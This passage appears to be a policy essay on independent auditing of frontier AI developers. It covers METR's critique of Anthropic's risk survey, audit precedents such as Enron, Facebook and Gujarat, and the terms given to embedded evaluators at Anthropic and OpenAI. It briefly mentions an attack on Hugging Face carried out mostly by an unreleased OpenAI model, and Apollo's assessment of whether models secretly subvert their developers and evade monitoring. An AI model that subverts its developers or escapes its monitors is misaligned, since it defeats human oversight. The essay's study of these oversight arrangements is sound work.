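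The third review was the most critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

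METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what was behind that sentence. METR had the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress and written answers to its own questions. It found several problems:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent counted as evidence of safety.
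- Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, which could have encouraged them to lower their estimates. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges.
- One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.
- Anthropic's argument covered only full automation. AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could also speed up progress dangerously.

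An outsider could have used public documents to criticise the sample size and the missing scenario. The miscounted answer, which METR treated as a significant issue, became known only because Anthropic told METR about it.

METR (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. That matters for future models because evidence from months of public use doesn't exist when a company is deciding whether to release one. A purely procedural review could have found no fault with the same report, since Anthropic had analysed the threat, reached a conclusion and published it.

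METR's reviews also have limits, since METR didn't examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't. METR's handling of the miscount is worth copying. Because Anthropic planned to correct it, METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of the expected changes, which kept the finding on record after the correction.

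### Platform audits and Facebook's privacy assessments

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they met the Act's obligations and any codes of conduct they signed up to. The auditor grades compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

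The European Commission's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act require reasonable assurance, the level that accountants give on a company's yearly accounts. The auditor must gather enough evidence to state that the company complied. Under limited assurance, a weaker standard, she states only that she noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. Her samples must be representative and account for changes to the service during the year, which would be just as necessary for a frequently updated chatbot. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, gave negative opinions even though the companies paid the auditors. The auditors found it harder to assess the Act's broader duties, such as reducing "systemic risks", because they first had to choose a benchmark.

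PricewaterhouseCoopers' assessment of Facebook went much worse. Under a 2012 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over misleading privacy claims, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked well enough to provide reasonable assurance throughout the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The scandal broke in March 2018, and a redacted copy of the assessment became public the following month.

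In fairness to PricewaterhouseCoopers, the app had collected much of the data before the assessment period began, and the redactions make it hard to tell what the firm knew. But the firm gave its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it, much as the reviewer of a safety framework works from the company's own account of its controls. A platform's auditor instead works from obligations that legislators wrote. Both regimes used the term "reasonable assurance", so a reader can learn little from the term alone.

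The Federal Trade Commission changed the terms for Facebook's assessors in 2019, when the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The assessors must now rely on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not base their findings primarily on what management tells them.

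## Auditors' independence and the terms on which they work inside companies

Facebook was paying PricewaterhouseCoopers when the firm gave its favourable opinion on the company's privacy programme. That doesn't prove the money affected the opinion, but a company that chooses its auditor, pays her and decides what she may see can influence her conclusion in each of these ways, even if she is honest.

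### Choosing, paying and admitting the auditor

Suppose five honest auditors differ in how strictly they grade a chatbot's answers about self-harm. Testing the same model, they would report failure rates of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 percent. A company that knows their earlier work can hire the most lenient one and truthfully announce that an independent auditor found a failure rate of 1 percent, half the average of the five.

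An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron's fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so an auditor's size does little to protect its independence if the partners in charge of an account depend on that account.

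Koivula and Tlaie also warn that evaluators may own shares in the company they are examining or hope to be hired by it. Many people qualified to assess frontier models have worked for a developer, and they often can't sell their shares in it for some time.

An auditor who takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. METR, for example, needs access to unreleased models for much of its research, and a developer annoyed by one report could grant less access next time. The company can also influence the findings by limiting which staff the auditor meets and which models she tests. Everything in her report may then be true, even though she never saw the most important evidence.

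### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting plants had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

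- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- A second team measured the same pollutants again for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

The researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better auditors.

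Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings were spread). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator.

The trial is strong evidence that the terms on which auditors work affect what they report. It can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced most of the parts together.

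Back-checks would transfer best to frontier AI. A second team could grade a random fifth of an auditor's transcripts without knowing her verdicts, or rerun her tests on the same model version. Some disagreement would be innocent, since the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If the second team and the auditor disagree on 50 transcripts, and her verdict favored the company in 40, chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance.

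Assigning auditors to companies at random is harder when there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to examine them. Some of those organisations specialise, for example in biological weapons, and each needs security clearance from the company. A regulator could still choose at random among the qualified organisations, but the same auditor and company would often be paired again.

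The Gujarat trial also had a regulator that could punish plants, including by closing them, whereas a developer that gets a bad report under the voluntary White House accord mainly risks embarrassment. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, evaluators such as METR haven't been caught inventing results. Their work is more likely to suffer from a narrow scope or missing evidence, and assigning evaluators at random wouldn't help with either if the company still set the terms.

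### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside the company and have access to some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

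The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

**Anthropic's three tiers.** Anthropic is developing different terms for different evaluators:

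- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
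- The third tier has similar publication rights but gives evaluators access much like an employee's.

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. According to CNA, the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

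Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the model design from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. The METR team also has to keep its work from other METR staff, including those working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the team can't ask its most experienced colleagues whether a finding makes sense.

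OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The table takes Anthropic's terms from CNA and Clubic, and OpenAI's from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, and the statements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a term that these sources don't give.

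| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Training runs, studied through the models' internal activity |
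| Duration | — | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before others talk in substance | — | — | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Evaluators may not own shares or depend on Anthropic financially | — | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
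| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | A final report, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
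| Escalation | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | — | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | — |

Apollo's pilot is the closest of the four to an audit, because Apollo will assess four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is the easiest to refute, since one confirmed attempt would be enough. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that access covers only agreed models and periods. The assessment would not cover an attempt by another model or at another time.

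METR will be free to set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the training run the two sides selected. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's work close to contract work. It doesn't fit the definition of an audit unless Goodfire also compares its findings with a stated claim or standard.

### What evaluators can publish

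Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids them to publish any results on such models. This restriction is serious because OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could have found the problem in advance but could not have warned the public. It could have warned OpenAI's board, whose Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

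Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, but without access to those logs it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

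OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But the rule is least useful to an auditor when the company has something to hide. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn much more if Apollo could also name the subject of the attestation.

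A report on a related project at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. In November, METR used interviews and internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible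 interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to speed up their research, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules, who could repeat METR's analysis and report whether she agreed.

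McCandlish also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. The embedded team's agreement allows only narrow categories of redaction, but the two projects' terms may differ less than that suggests. Anthropic's October announcement gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and an evaluator would probably need to discuss both to explain why research is speeding up.

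The OpenAI pilots are too recent to have produced final reports by early December 2026. Transluce's six weeks will end in January, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March if they started after the announcement.

### Altman's September pledge

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. It will see some internal tests, a large number of transcripts and the written reasoning of a handful of models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

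Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. None of the organisations can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge, which OpenAI didn't mention in its announcement.

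OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for assessing timely safety claims.

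The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would have trouble doing most jobs. In its reply, OpenAI explains why the access might grow but doesn't show that it already matches what Altman promised. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, was willing to offer more in its arrangement with METR, announced a month earlier. However, Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

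### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story carried by KJZZ. OpenAI and the former employees disagree about why they were dismissed.

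Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

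OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", a statement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the Wall Street Journal. On 9 October the company added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. In that statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to argue the details in public, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

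Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the three dismissed researchers shared, with whom and under which rules. A company can't let staff send anything they like to outsiders, even trusted ones. But an employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing. The researchers warned of this effect, which could occur even if OpenAI had no bad motive. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign METR as an assessor in November, though Korbak regards the new terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

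A written rule would reduce the problem if it listed the topics that staff may discuss with an evaluator without asking permission, and stated that nobody will be punished for honest answers about them. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private staff interviews. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much more restrictive, because OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates.

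Existing law gives limited protection to staff who speak to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at large frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to.

### Common terms for evaluators

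The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems independently, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, covering their independence, their access and how openly they can report. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI.

A shared standard makes reports easier to compare. Two evaluators may both report no serious problem, but the finding means less from one who couldn't choose her own tests or needed permission to publish. If both describe their conditions under the same headings, readers can see the difference. An evaluator can also cite the standard when a company asks her to accept worse terms.

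However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators who want access have little bargaining power because a developer that finds one organisation's conditions too strict can invite another. The standard also covers outside evaluation in general, so OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards of its own is partly fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

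*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it both audited the company and did other business with it.

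Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $10 million would pay for at most ten audits at the second of their four assurance levels.

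An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would remove the direct payment from company to auditor, as the central fund did in Gujarat. The fund would work less well if companies could veto its choices or withdraw when they disliked a report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the first money, so the nonprofit's independence would need protection from the start. Companies would still control auditors' access unless a law required them to grant it.

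**Accreditation and rotation.** An accreditation body would check that auditors are competent, secure and free of conflicts of interest. California's voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors is a first step. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave very few people eligible, because recent employees of the developers hold much of the relevant expertise. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to move to a different company after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. The field is so small that METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and rotation would soon send evaluators back to companies they had examined before.

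**Legal protection.** Researchers who test a product without the company's permission may break its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which developers would promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. This promise would matter most to auditors who buy ordinary accounts to check whether the public gets the same model. Evaluators inside a company need different protection. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a confidential channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

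After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the accounting firms that audit listed companies and inspects samples of their work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that firms hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The share across all audits was probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. Even so, financial auditors often fall short despite detailed standards and a century of practice.

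An equivalent body for AI could reopen an auditor's files, question her and have another team repeat some of her tests. It would need the right to see unredacted evidence; otherwise companies could block its inspections as easily as they block publication. It could also compare auditors across companies and notice if one auditor almost never reported a problem. With only a few audits a year, such patterns would take a long time to appear, so repeating tests would be more useful at first.

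### Six people in a large company

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputed the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, adding that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Neither man offered evidence of how much a team of six can cover.

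Whether a team is large enough depends on its task. Apollo's six people will have about 24 person-months for four claims, or six per claim, which may be enough for a serious look at the agreed models. METR's team at Anthropic has a much broader assignment. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model to get through the transcripts from a single incident. A team that follows a whole company will have far more material and will depend even more on such help.

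A small team can reach reliable conclusions about a large company by sampling its records at random, because reliability depends on how many records the team checks and hardly at all on how many the company has. But the team would need a complete list of the records and permission to open any that were selected. Even sixty evaluators couldn't reach conclusions as reliable if they had access only to documents and employees the company had picked.
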